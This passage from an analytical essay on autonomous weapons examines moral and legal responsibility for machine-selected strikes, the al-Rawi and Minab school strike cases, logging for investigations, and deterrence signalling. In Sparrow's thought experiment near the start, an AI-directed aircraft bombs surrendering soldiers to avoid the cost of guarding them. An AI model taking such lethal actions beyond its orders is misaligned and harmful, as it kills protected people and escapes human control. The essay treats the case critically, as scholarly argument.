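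The Review Conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The group can now write much more exact rules on human control. But it still works by consensus, so any state that opposed a treaty this year can oppose one again after the two years.

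## Who is morally responsible when a machine chose the target

One reason to want human control over weapons is that someone should have to answer for a wrongful killing. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Himmelreich, 2019, *Responsibility for Killer Robots*).

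In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues against autonomous weapons by imagining an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and its orders are clear. It attacks for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A soldier who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom to charge when a machine does it.

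1. People are responsible for a killing only if they could control and foresee it.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses the target, its programmers and its commander could do neither.
3. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
4. So nobody is responsible for the killing.
5. A war is just only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

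Sparrow argues that programmers are to blame if they were careless, but not if they warned the buyer that the weapon might pick wrong targets, because the buyer then accepted that risk. If the weapon learns from experience, it may also come to act in ways its programmers could not predict. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, since her order did not determine what the machine did. Sparrow considers punishing the machine itself by docking its wages, locking it up or destroying it, but concludes that none of these would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that calls for human sympathy. An army would gain little from using such machines in place of soldiers, because losing one in battle would matter as much as losing a soldier.

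Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. He accepts that an officer who decides to fire a merely unpredictable weapon remains responsible, just as with long-range artillery. A munition that circles a valley searching for launchers that match a stored profile is probably this kind of weapon. The agents Davidovic describes, which interpret orders and set their own sub-goals, are closer to Sparrow's aircraft.

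### Control over a risk

Himmelreich rejects the second step. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if she gave it and would not occur if she didn't. Suppose she sends the munition to search the valley and it hits a timber lorry. She did not control the strike on the lorry, because in similar situations the same order would have led to a strike on another vehicle, or on none. But she did control whether anyone in the valley was at risk from the munition, and Himmelreich thinks this is enough for her to be responsible.

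Himmelreich gives the example of a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that reason. The killer has bad intentions, though, and the commander may have good ones, so Himmelreich adds a second example. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to reach an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The head of the team has to explain why the risk was worth taking, and perhaps apologise, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless, so a person can be answerable for a death without being to blame for it.

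Sparrow's defenders can reply by comparing the machine with a lieutenant. If a commander sends a lieutenant who shoots surrendering soldiers, she is responsible for sending him and he is responsible for shooting them. If she sends a machine that does the same, Himmelreich's account holds her responsible only for sending it. In a passage Himmelreich quotes, *Robots and respect* (Sparrow 2016) suggests that a machine may have enough agency to disrupt the "transmission" of its operator's intention without being a full moral agent.

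Whether the lieutenant's share of responsibility is missing depends on the machine. A munition that compares shapes with a stored profile has no motives to condemn, so, as with a shell, there is no such share to be missing. If a machine could decide to bomb prisoners to avoid the burden of guarding them, it would be harder to deny that a share was missing.

Himmelreich focuses on control and mostly sets foresight aside. A commander may control a risk without knowing how large it is. If she could have asked how often the munition mistakes lorries for launchers, she was reckless not to. If the supplier hid the test results, the supplier is to blame. Her ignorance alone therefore does not create a responsibility gap, which would require an error that nobody caused through carelessness and nobody could reasonably have found beforehand.

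### An error rate that leaves nobody to blame

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that there can be deaths for which nobody is to blame, but deny that this makes a weapon unjust. They start with a bridge that has a 5-ton limit. If it collapses under a 7-ton truck, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if it falls after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

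Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for the reliability a system ought to have. For a weapon, public authorities would set this level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it was meant for. Suppose a fair level allowed the weapon to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants. If everyone had done their job, nobody would be to blame for the attack on that civilian. Regulators could not tell from a single death whether the weapon met its standard, just as they cannot tell from one patient's hallucinations whether a malaria drug causes them too often. They would need records of many attacks.

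Simpson and Müller set two conditions for a fair level of risk. Civilians must face a lower risk of unjust death than they would from an all-human force, and the risk must be as low as is technically feasible. Reducing total deaths is not enough, which they show with an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would reduce expected deaths to 11, but would raise the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. Another would reduce expected deaths to 10 by removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest. The first policy sacrifices some people for others, while the second makes everyone safer, though unequally. They think autonomous weapons could be like the second policy, removing the danger to the attacker's soldiers and reducing it for the other side's civilians.

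A munition could halve the risk to civilians overall but triple it for drivers of timber lorries, which soldiers would have recognised. Those drivers would be in the position of the million people in the first policy. If precautions must be justifiable to each person, as Simpson and Müller believe, a lower average risk is not enough to pass the test, and testers would have to look for groups that the software puts in more danger. The comparison also assumes that the war would happen anyway, but Simpson and Müller concede that such weapons might make governments too ready to start one.

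Simpson and Müller's tolerance level suits weapons whose goals programmers have fixed. For machines like Sparrow's aircraft, they use a different argument. Sparrow compares such machines with child soldiers, who make real decisions but are too young to bear full responsibility. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are undoubtedly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted in central Africa. It is negligent to arm someone who is not competent to use a weapon. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible. But if sending such a machine into battle is like arming a child, nobody should send one, which was Sparrow's conclusion.

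Sparrow's main reason for the fifth step is respect. He argues that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for accidents, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. Simpson and Müller's scheme can give the relatives a partial answer, since an official could explain that the weapon's error rate was lower than that of soldiers and as low as engineers could make it. The relatives could then dispute the figures. The scheme can satisfy the demand for respect if that requires only an explanation from someone with the authority to give it. Neither the scheme nor ordinary artillery can satisfy a demand for a culprit for every death.

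### Responsibility accepted in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Sparrow had already considered holding the commander responsible for everything, and objected that this would risk punishing her for things she could not control.

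Her consent removes much of that unfairness, provided she was free to refuse. But it protects people in the valley only if she can also see the test results, shorten the search or cancel the launch, because accepting responsibility gives her a reason to use those powers. A captain who can do none of these things, and whose career depends on signing, would be responsible in little more than name.

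Others think armies already have the means to assign responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that armies can solve the problem within their chain of command. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that any gap results from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. His example is a US Navy captain who is asleep when her crew's negligence causes a collision. She loses her command because she was supposed to build a crew that acts responsibly without her.

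The captain is a good model for deciding who must answer, but a poorer one for deciding who is to blame, because she could train and discipline her crew, whereas a commander who receives a finished munition may be able to decide only whether, where and for how long to use it.

Filler also warns of "moral car washing," in which senior leaders claim they lacked knowledge or control and the blame falls on their subordinates.

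### The moral crumple zone

Blame for an automated system's failure can pass down to the operator nearest the machine, even if that person had limited control over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Managers had known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging, but chose not to shut the reactor down. Workers trying to clear the pipe set off the accident, in which a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks a front-page headline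 blamed human error.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew about the icing problem and was starting to replace the sensors, but had not yet replaced this plane's. Under the certification standards Elish cites, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, only the pilot can officially be at fault. A rule that counted targeting software as sound whenever an officer had 20 seconds to object would put the blame on the officer in much the same way.

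The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a highly publicised accident. On that view, an operator would be more likely to take the blame for a strike on a family that is shown on television the same evening than for an error rate that emerges from a year of records.

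Elish studied a few well-known accidents, mostly through American news coverage, so her cases show that this happens but not how often. The operators also made mistakes. The Air France pilots had enough height and information to recover, and the operators at Three Mile Island shut off the pumps. It would be wrong to excuse them or to end the inquiry with them.

An officer who approves targets proposed by software could easily become the next such operator. Sparrow asked in 2007 whether a pilot who fires because of false information from an AI is responsible for the result. Like Davidovic, Villar doubts in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* that approving a finished target profile amounts to judgement. She does not object to software that only displays information for the officer to assess.

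### One strike and five people

Suppose software scores vehicles from 0 to 100 for how closely they resemble rocket launchers, and proposes as a target every vehicle that reaches a cut-off. One lorry scores 83, which is high enough to be proposed. A strike on it kills the driver and his son, and the lorry turns out to have been carrying timber.

The supplier had reported, on page 60 of its test results, that the software mistook one in ten timber lorries for a launcher, compared with one in a hundred lorries of other kinds. A major read a summary that left this out and set the minimum score for proposing a target at 80. At 90, the software would not have proposed the lorry. The commander ordered her officers to decide on each proposal within two minutes, and did not ask what mistakes the software tended to make. An analyst looked at the full image and typed "timber?" in a comment box. The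 approving officer could refuse any strike, but his screen showed only the score, the location and a cropped picture, and he approved this one after ninety seconds.

An investigator might look for someone among the five who both knew that this was a timber lorry and could have stopped the strike, and find no one. The analyst suspected it was but could not stop the strike, the officer could have stopped it but had not seen her comment, and the other three had never heard of this lorry. The investigator would therefore report a responsibility gap.

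A second investigator asks who approved the strike. The officer did, so he loses his post. He has become a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a wider system's failure. The cut-off stays at 80, comments entered in the box still reach no one, and the next timber lorry is in as much danger as the last.

A third investigator asks what each person knew or should have found out about the risk, and what they could have done about it.

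| Person | What they knew or could have found out | What they could have done | When they are to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The error rate for timber lorries | Put it in the summary | If they knew that buyers read only the summary |
| Major who set the cut-off | The same rate, on page 60 | Raise the cut-off, or exclude roads near sawmills | If he had time to read the report |
| Commander | That two minutes allowed only a brief check | Ask about errors, allow more time or suspend the software | If the war did not require that pace, or if she could have asked and did not |
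| Analyst | That the load might be timber | Telephone the officer | If she knew he could not see comments and had a way to reach him |
| Approving officer | That he had only a cropped picture | Ask for the full image, or refuse | If he could have had the image in time, or refused without punishment |

If the major had time to read the report and the commander could easily have asked, they deserve most of the blame. The supplier deserves some for burying the figure, and the analyst probably none. The officer's share depends on how his superiors treated refusals.

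Changing one fact can shift the blame. If the supplier had deleted the figure, most of the blame would fall on the supplier. If the officer had had the full image and twenty minutes, he would bear most of it. Now suppose the five had read and checked everything, and the software failed because of a kind of cover nobody had seen before that morning. Nobody would then be to blame, and the deaths could fall within the errors that Simpson and Müller would tolerate. The commander would still have to explain why she took the risk, as in Himmelreich's example of the mountain rescue.

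Even a fair division of blame may seem inadequate to the family, since two people are dead and nobody did anything worse than skip a page or hurry a colleague. This is common in large organisations, where small faults by several people can add up to a disaster. Schulzke and Filler are probably right that the chain of command can cope with software like this. It would struggle more with an agent that decides for itself what to look for, because the supplier might have no stable error rate to put on page 60. The main question would then be who allowed the force to use software whose mistakes nobody could describe.

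### Records and the people who must answer

Filler distinguishes traceability, which lets investigators reconstruct from logs and data how a system arrived at an output, from accountability, which requires a particular person to answer for the consequences. He points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software can leave a better record of the information used and the options rejected than a tired officer's memory can.

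Whoever decides what the software records influences who takes the blame. In the example, a full log would show that the analyst's comment never reached the officer's screen, which would clear the officer of having ignored it. A log with only his name and the time of approval would help make him the scapegoat.

A force can have traceability without accountability. An autonomous munition could store every comparison that led it to attack a lorry, and the force could file the data without requiring anyone to explain why it sent the munition there. By contrast, a ship's captain who was asleep in her cabin has to answer for a collision even if no log mentions her. The US Senate committee's draft calls for records like the munition's, but its phrase "ultimate human responsibility" does not specify which person is responsible.

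A force can settle who is responsible before the first strike by naming who answers for the cut-off, the time limit and the test results, and by giving those people the power to change them. This would have given the major a good reason to read page 60.

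## Who can be held to account in law

The timber driver's relatives might accept that several people shared the blame and still want a court to rule on it. They could try several legal routes, each requiring different proof. A criminal court looks for a guilty mind, while a claim against a state can succeed even if every soldier acted in good faith. The difficulty of establishing responsibility also depends on the technology. Blanchard and Bruun are concerned about whether users of autonomous weapons can reasonably foresee and control the effects. They also worry that people using decision-support software will rely on it too much in their legal assessments and passively approve its output.

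### The officer who believed the software

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes individuals liable for war crimes. Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Someone intends a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

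The officer who approved the strike on the timber lorry believed it was a launcher. He meant to destroy the vehicle, but the relevant war crime requires intent to attack civilians, which he lacked. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the necessary intent or knowledge, and the treaty does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who trusted a wrong recommendation will therefore usually escape conviction, however little he checked.

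A commander who sends a munition over the busy road is at greater risk of conviction if she knows that about half its matches will be lorries. If it makes four attacks, the chance that it hits at least one lorry is about 94 per cent. ICC judges have interpreted "in the ordinary course of events" as virtual certainty, so a prosecutor might come close to meeting that standard. But the error rate cannot be the only test, because even a low rate makes a mistake very likely over enough attacks. Software that gets one attack in a hundred wrong has a 99 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 500 attacks, and so does an army of careful soldiers with the same error rate.

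Marta Bo, an international criminal lawyer, examined the mental element of this crime in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice*. People who use such weapons are more likely to take a risk with civilians' lives than to set out to kill them. Their liability therefore often depends on whether the crime covers recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In 2003, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it did when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. In 2009, ICC judges decided in the Jean-Pierre Bemba case that Article 30 excludes recklessness.

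Even a rule against recklessness would not cover an officer who never doubted the software, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. Automation bias therefore gives him some legal protection. Similarly, the major who skipped page 60 of the test results is less exposed to liability than one who read it and left the cut-off at 80.

National military law can punish carelessness, but armies often do not bring cases to trial. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 of its personnel and prosecuted none. General Joseph Votel, who presented the findings, said that the term "war crime" typically applied to intentional acts. No AI was involved in the attack, so AI did not create this limit on criminal law.

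### Command responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the one in Article 30, so a commander who never asked what mistakes her software made could be liable under Article 28.

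Gerald Mako writes in his essay for the Lieber Institute that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons because it assumes control over human subordinates. But he later writes that a commander who deploys a weapon with serious, foreseeable defects can be liable under the same doctrine. The wording of Article 28 favours his first position, because it applies only when a commander's forces commit crimes, and a munition cannot commit one. A prosecutor could still charge the commander over her own decision to launch the weapon, but would have to prove intent and knowledge.

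Decision-support software leaves human subordinates to approve the strikes, but this avoids the problem only if the approving officer commits a crime. If he honestly believed that the lorry was a launcher, he committed no crime, and his commander has nothing to answer for under Article 28. An officer who approves targets he believes are civilians does commit a crime, and a commander who ignored signs of this could be liable too.

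Military rules are broader. According to NDTV, the revised US targeting manual makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use. A superior could cite this rule to dismiss a commander, but it does not create a crime. JURIST reports that the chair of the UN talks similarly asked states in April to operate autonomous weapons under "a responsible chain of command and control".

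### Claims against the state

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation if it breaks the rules. Mako thinks it is hard to attribute a machine's unpredictable actions to a state, but this is not very persuasive when the state's own soldiers launched the machine. It is harder to prove a breach, such as a failure to do everything feasible to verify the target.

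Displacing human judgement may even make it easier to prove that a government failed to do everything feasible. It cannot easily claim otherwise if its officers had 20 seconds to check each name.

The claimant also needs a court, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. The United States ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. Iran was still able to sue over Flight 655, the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down, under treaties that both countries had joined. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the victims' families without admitting liability. In 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from one of those treaties, a 1955 friendship agreement. Families who sue by themselves usually face state immunity. Mako adds that secrecy over a system's design and training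 data can keep the evidence from them.

### Reviewing software that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. A review can prevent harm and later show what the state knew, but it does not compensate anyone.

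A review tests one version of the software in particular conditions. If the review takes three months and engineers retrain the software every two weeks, about six newer versions will exist by the time lawyers approve the tested one. Reviewers could keep a fixed set of test cases, including timber lorries, ambulances and people with raised hands, and block any new version that does worse on one of them. This would catch a decline only in cases that somebody thought to include, so it would miss failures caused by a new kind of lorry cover. An agent that learns from memory can also change its behaviour without a new version.

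The UN draft's rule against weapons changing their own mission parameters would not stop engineers from changing the software between missions. Lawyers also disagree about whether targeting software counts as a "means or method of warfare" under Article 36, so a program that puts a building on a missile's target list may not get the legal review that the missile itself requires.

### Suing the supplier

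US law gives weapons suppliers two strong defences. Under one, which the Supreme Court set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not. The maker of the launcher software could cite page 60 as its warning. *Boyle* gives suppliers a reason to disclose error rates but little reason to make sure anyone reads them.

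The other defence applies to combat. Relatives of the Flight 655 passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped build the Aegis system on the Vincennes. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims because the ship had been in combat. American courts have since disagreed about how far this defence protects contractors who disobey the military's instructions, but contractors who follow them are in a much stronger position.

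### Compensation without a crime

A driver who carelessly runs someone over may owe damages without being a murderer. Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in *War Torts* (2016) that international law needs a similar distinction. Under her proposal, states would be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law involving autonomous weapons, and victims would not have to prove that anyone intended the violation.

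A 1972 treaty sets a similar rule for spacecraft, making a state liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, regardless of fault. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978.

Liability might also make armies more careful if compensation is high enough. Suppose an extra check costs $20,000 per strike and removes a 5 per cent chance of killing three civilians, or 0.15 deaths on average. If compensation is $100,000 a death, the check saves an average of $15,000, and a force that considered only money would skip it. At $200,000 a death, the check saves $30,000, and the same force would carry it out. A rich state might still choose to pay compensation so that it can fight quickly.

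If the scheme covered only autonomous weapons, a family would have to prove what kind of system chose the target. The limit might also tempt a force to use a less accurate weapon that carries no liability. Crootof later avoids both problems by extending compensation to civilian harm in war more generally, including harm from lawful attacks. States would presumably resist that even more, since it would cost them more.

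### Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who, according to his brother, was standing a few metres away. He has become known as the first acknowledged civilian victim of an AI-assisted strike, but no US official appears to have acknowledged that he was a civilian killed in an AI-assisted strike.

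Later in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), said that machine learning had helped to identify targets for the strikes. The military separately accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The condolence letter it sent his family in January 2025 did not explain the strike, and his brother says that the military paid nothing.

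Airwars and The Independent put these admissions together and asked Centcom whether AI had caused the mistake. A spokesperson first replied that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that Centcom had no way of knowing whether this strike was among those that Moore had described. The two replies can both be true, but the second makes the first nearly worthless as evidence. If nobody recorded which strikes used AI, an inquiry would find no indication of it even if AI had been used.

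The Independent describes al-Rawi as the first civilian killed in a series of strikes in which the US acknowledged using AI. Marijan goes further and says the US acknowledged using it in the specific strike that killed him. There is some reason to suspect the software, since Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30 per cent in desert terrain like that of western Iraq. But the software may have identified the car correctly, or played no part in the strike.

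Even the admission of al-Rawi's death is not entirely clear. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the group's file on the strike, records that a US report of December 2024 admitted two civilian deaths without specifying whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. One source listed al-Rawi among the "martyrs" of a brigade, though most said he belonged to no armed group. The letter to his family is better evidence that the military counted him as a civilian. But the letter does not amount to an admission that the strike was unlawful, because the law permits some incidental harm to civilians in an attack on a military objective.

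### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US–Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The US administration at first tried to blame Iran, but weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a US missile that Iran does not have. According to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible.

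Reports of the death toll differ. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175 in March, and ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gave more than 165 in June. Minab's prosecutor gave the most detailed count, a final toll of 156, in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks this down into 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Bloomberg puts the number of children at 123. Tehran Times' *Massie forces House vote to impeach Hegseth over Iran war* reports that most of the children were girls, which contradicts the prosecutor's count. Searchers recovered more than 1,000 human remains and body parts, which may explain some of the differences.

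As of early December, the Pentagon appears not to have published its findings on the Iran school strike. Most of what is known about them comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which cited more than two dozen current and former officials. Several outlets have repeated Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement adds little independent support. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, investigators found that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack. In October, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said it was continuing. A House committee's bill would require the final report within 30 days of completion, but this would not help much if the Pentagon never declares it complete.

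The mistake began in a US database that still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Guard compound, but by about 2017 walls and separate entrances had divided it from the military area. Satellite images from the following year showed a football field. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*.

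Planners then had little time to discover the error. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff used Maven to cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon had reduced the teams that assess risks to civilians, and no one from those teams reviewed the site. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting faults in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software.

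If these accounts are right, people relied on the software for a check it was not performing. That would be both automation bias and human error, so the accounts are compatible with Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an earlier report based on unnamed sources. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing reported so far establishes that an AI system decided to attack a school.

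It is not publicly known whether Maven proposed the site, ranked it, or only displayed a target that people had chosen earlier. It is also not known whether slower work would have saved the children. Someone with an hour to check the site might have opened a recent image, or might have trusted a record that had gone uncorrected for years.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court needs to convict, and the Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attack as a separate crime. The United States, Iran and Iraq are not members of the International Criminal Court, though Iran or Iraq could accept its jurisdiction over crimes committed on their territory.

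| Route | Al-Rawi | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | No public evidence that anyone knew he was beside the car | Planners apparently believed that the school was a military site |
| Command responsibility | No known crime by a subordinate | No known crime by a subordinate, unless the inquiry found that someone knew about the school |
| State responsibility | His family would have to show that the attack was unlawful, not just that it killed him | Strong evidence of poor verification, but no obvious court |
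| Supplier liability | Nobody can show that software chose the car | Contracts reportedly leave the quality of the data to the government |
| War torts for autonomous weapons only | Probably no claim | Probably no claim, since people appear to have approved the target |
| War torts for all civilian harm | Strong claim | Strong claim |

Politicians can still hold officials to account when courts cannot. In November, Representative Thomas Massie forced the House to schedule a vote on whether to advance the impeachment of Pete Hegseth, partly over the Minab strike and his cuts to civilian protection. Impeachment could remove Hegseth from office, but it would not compensate the families or correct the database.

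### Records that would show what went wrong

To tell a human error from a machine error, an investigator needs to know what data the software had, what it produced, what appeared on the officer's screen, and how the officer responded. A copy of the data must be saved at the time of the strike, since someone may correct the database the next day.

| What the records show | Where the error arose |
|---|---|
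| The data were wrong and the software repeated them | In the database and among the people who maintain it |
| The data were right but the software mislabelled the target | In the software |
| The software raised a doubt that never reached the screen | In the design of the display |
| The warning was on the screen and the officer approved anyway | With the officer, or with whoever set his time limit |

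The investigator can test the software by running the same version again on the stored data. This may not work for an agent built on a language model, which can give a different answer the second time and may have changed its memory since, so its log would have to include each search it made and each result it discarded. Records of refused proposals are also useful, because they show whether officers ever disagreed with the software.

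The reported findings on Minab fit the table's top row, but the other rows are still possible. Maven's logs might show that it received the 2019 note but did not use it, or that it was not connected to the system where the analyst had left the note.

Armed forces and their intelligence agencies hold most of the operational records, while suppliers hold many of the development and test records. Much of this material is secret, and no common international standard sets out what the logs must contain. Marijan wants states to document decisions throughout a system's life in a form that outsiders can review; otherwise the organisation under investigation controls the evidence.

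Airwars reports that the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency uses AI so routinely that it created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. If staff copied that notice into each strike's file, Centcom could at least tell al-Rawi's family whether such a product had helped to select the car. Investigators also need the version of Maven that planners had in February, because Palantir has added tools since Minab that look for facts that would disqualify a target.

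## Why deterrent signals depend on who decides

Governments watch each other's ships, aircraft and missiles for evidence of what the people in charge will do next. A move that no person decided on is poor evidence of that, so an adversary has reason to ask whether a person or a machine made the decision. Investigators ask the same question about the choice of a target, but they do so to assign responsibility.

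Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making them expect to be worse off if they do. It combines a threat to meet an attack with force and an assurance not to attack if the adversary holds back. An intruder told to "stop or I'll fire" has little reason to stop if he expects the guard to fire anyway. Automation can affect both the threat and the assurance.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

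A government that would never fight for an island can promise to defend it as firmly as one that would. Its adversary therefore looks for a costly signal, an act that a bluffing state would be less willing to take than a state that would keep its promise.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance, for example to mobilise troops. The money is gone whether or not she later fights, but a government that cared little about the dispute would probably not have spent it. A leader ties her hands by arranging to suffer later if she backs down, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish her for abandoning.

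In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. A leader who ties her hands loses nothing by it if the adversary gives way, but she may have to fight if it doesn't.

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek adds instalment costs, which a state commits to incurring over time, and reducible costs, which it incurs at the start but can partly offset through later actions.

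Sending a warship usually signals resolve in several ways. The fuel and wages are sunk costs. If an attack killed some of the crew, voters would probably demand a response, so sending the ship also ties the leader's hands. An uncrewed boat is usually cheaper and puts no sailors at risk, and a leader who loses one can treat it as lost property. Sending one may therefore be a weaker signal of her resolve.

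### The threat that leaves something to chance

Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would ruin both sides. The economist Thomas Schelling explains in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) how such a threat can still work. A leader can create a situation in which war might break out whatever she chooses, so she does not have to convince anyone that she would choose a catastrophic war.

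Schelling imagines a hitchhiker who pulls a gun on a driver. The driver accelerates and says he will kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver is unlikely to crash on purpose, but at that speed he might crash by accident. Both of them bear that risk until the hitchhiker ends it by giving up the gun. The tactic would fail if the car were perfectly safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, because no speed would create a moderate risk.

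Suppose an attacker gains 1 if nobody responds and loses X if somebody does. If the chance of a response is p, the attacker's expected payoff is (1 − p) − pX, which is negative when p exceeds 1/(1 + X). If it would lose four times what it could gain, a chance of response above 20 per cent is enough to deter it.

A higher chance would deter this attacker too, but Schelling points out that threats can fail for reasons the threatener cannot control. Suppose one attacker in five cannot be deterred, and that successful deterrence is worth 1 to the defender and a fight is worth −10. If the defender has a chance p of having to fight when deterrence fails, the threat's expected value is 0.8 − 2p, so it is worth making only if p is below 40 per cent. A threat with a 25 per cent chance of a response would therefore be worth making, but a threat of certain response would not.

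The element of chance can come from a false alarm, an ally, a panicking officer or a fault in the decision-making process. Schelling adds in *The Art of Commitment* that a state can get "a little credit" for being impulsive or unreliable. An autonomous weapon could also create this element of chance if the adversary thinks it may fire against its owner's wishes.

### An island defended by ships or drones

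Suppose a state is thinking of seizing an island. It gains 10 if nobody opposes it and loses 40 if the defender meets it with force, so it attacks whenever it thinks a response is less than 20 per cent likely. Defenders are either resolved and always respond, or bluffing and never do. The state initially thinks there is a 15 per cent chance that this defender is resolved.

The defender sends crewed ships. Suppose 90 per cent of resolved defenders would do this, but only 30 per cent of bluffers, because bluffers do not want to risk sailors for an island they will not fight for. Of 1,000 defenders, 150 are resolved and 850 are bluffing, so 135 resolved defenders and 255 bluffers send ships. The adversary now puts the chance that it faces a resolved defender at 135 in 390, or 35 per cent, and holds back.

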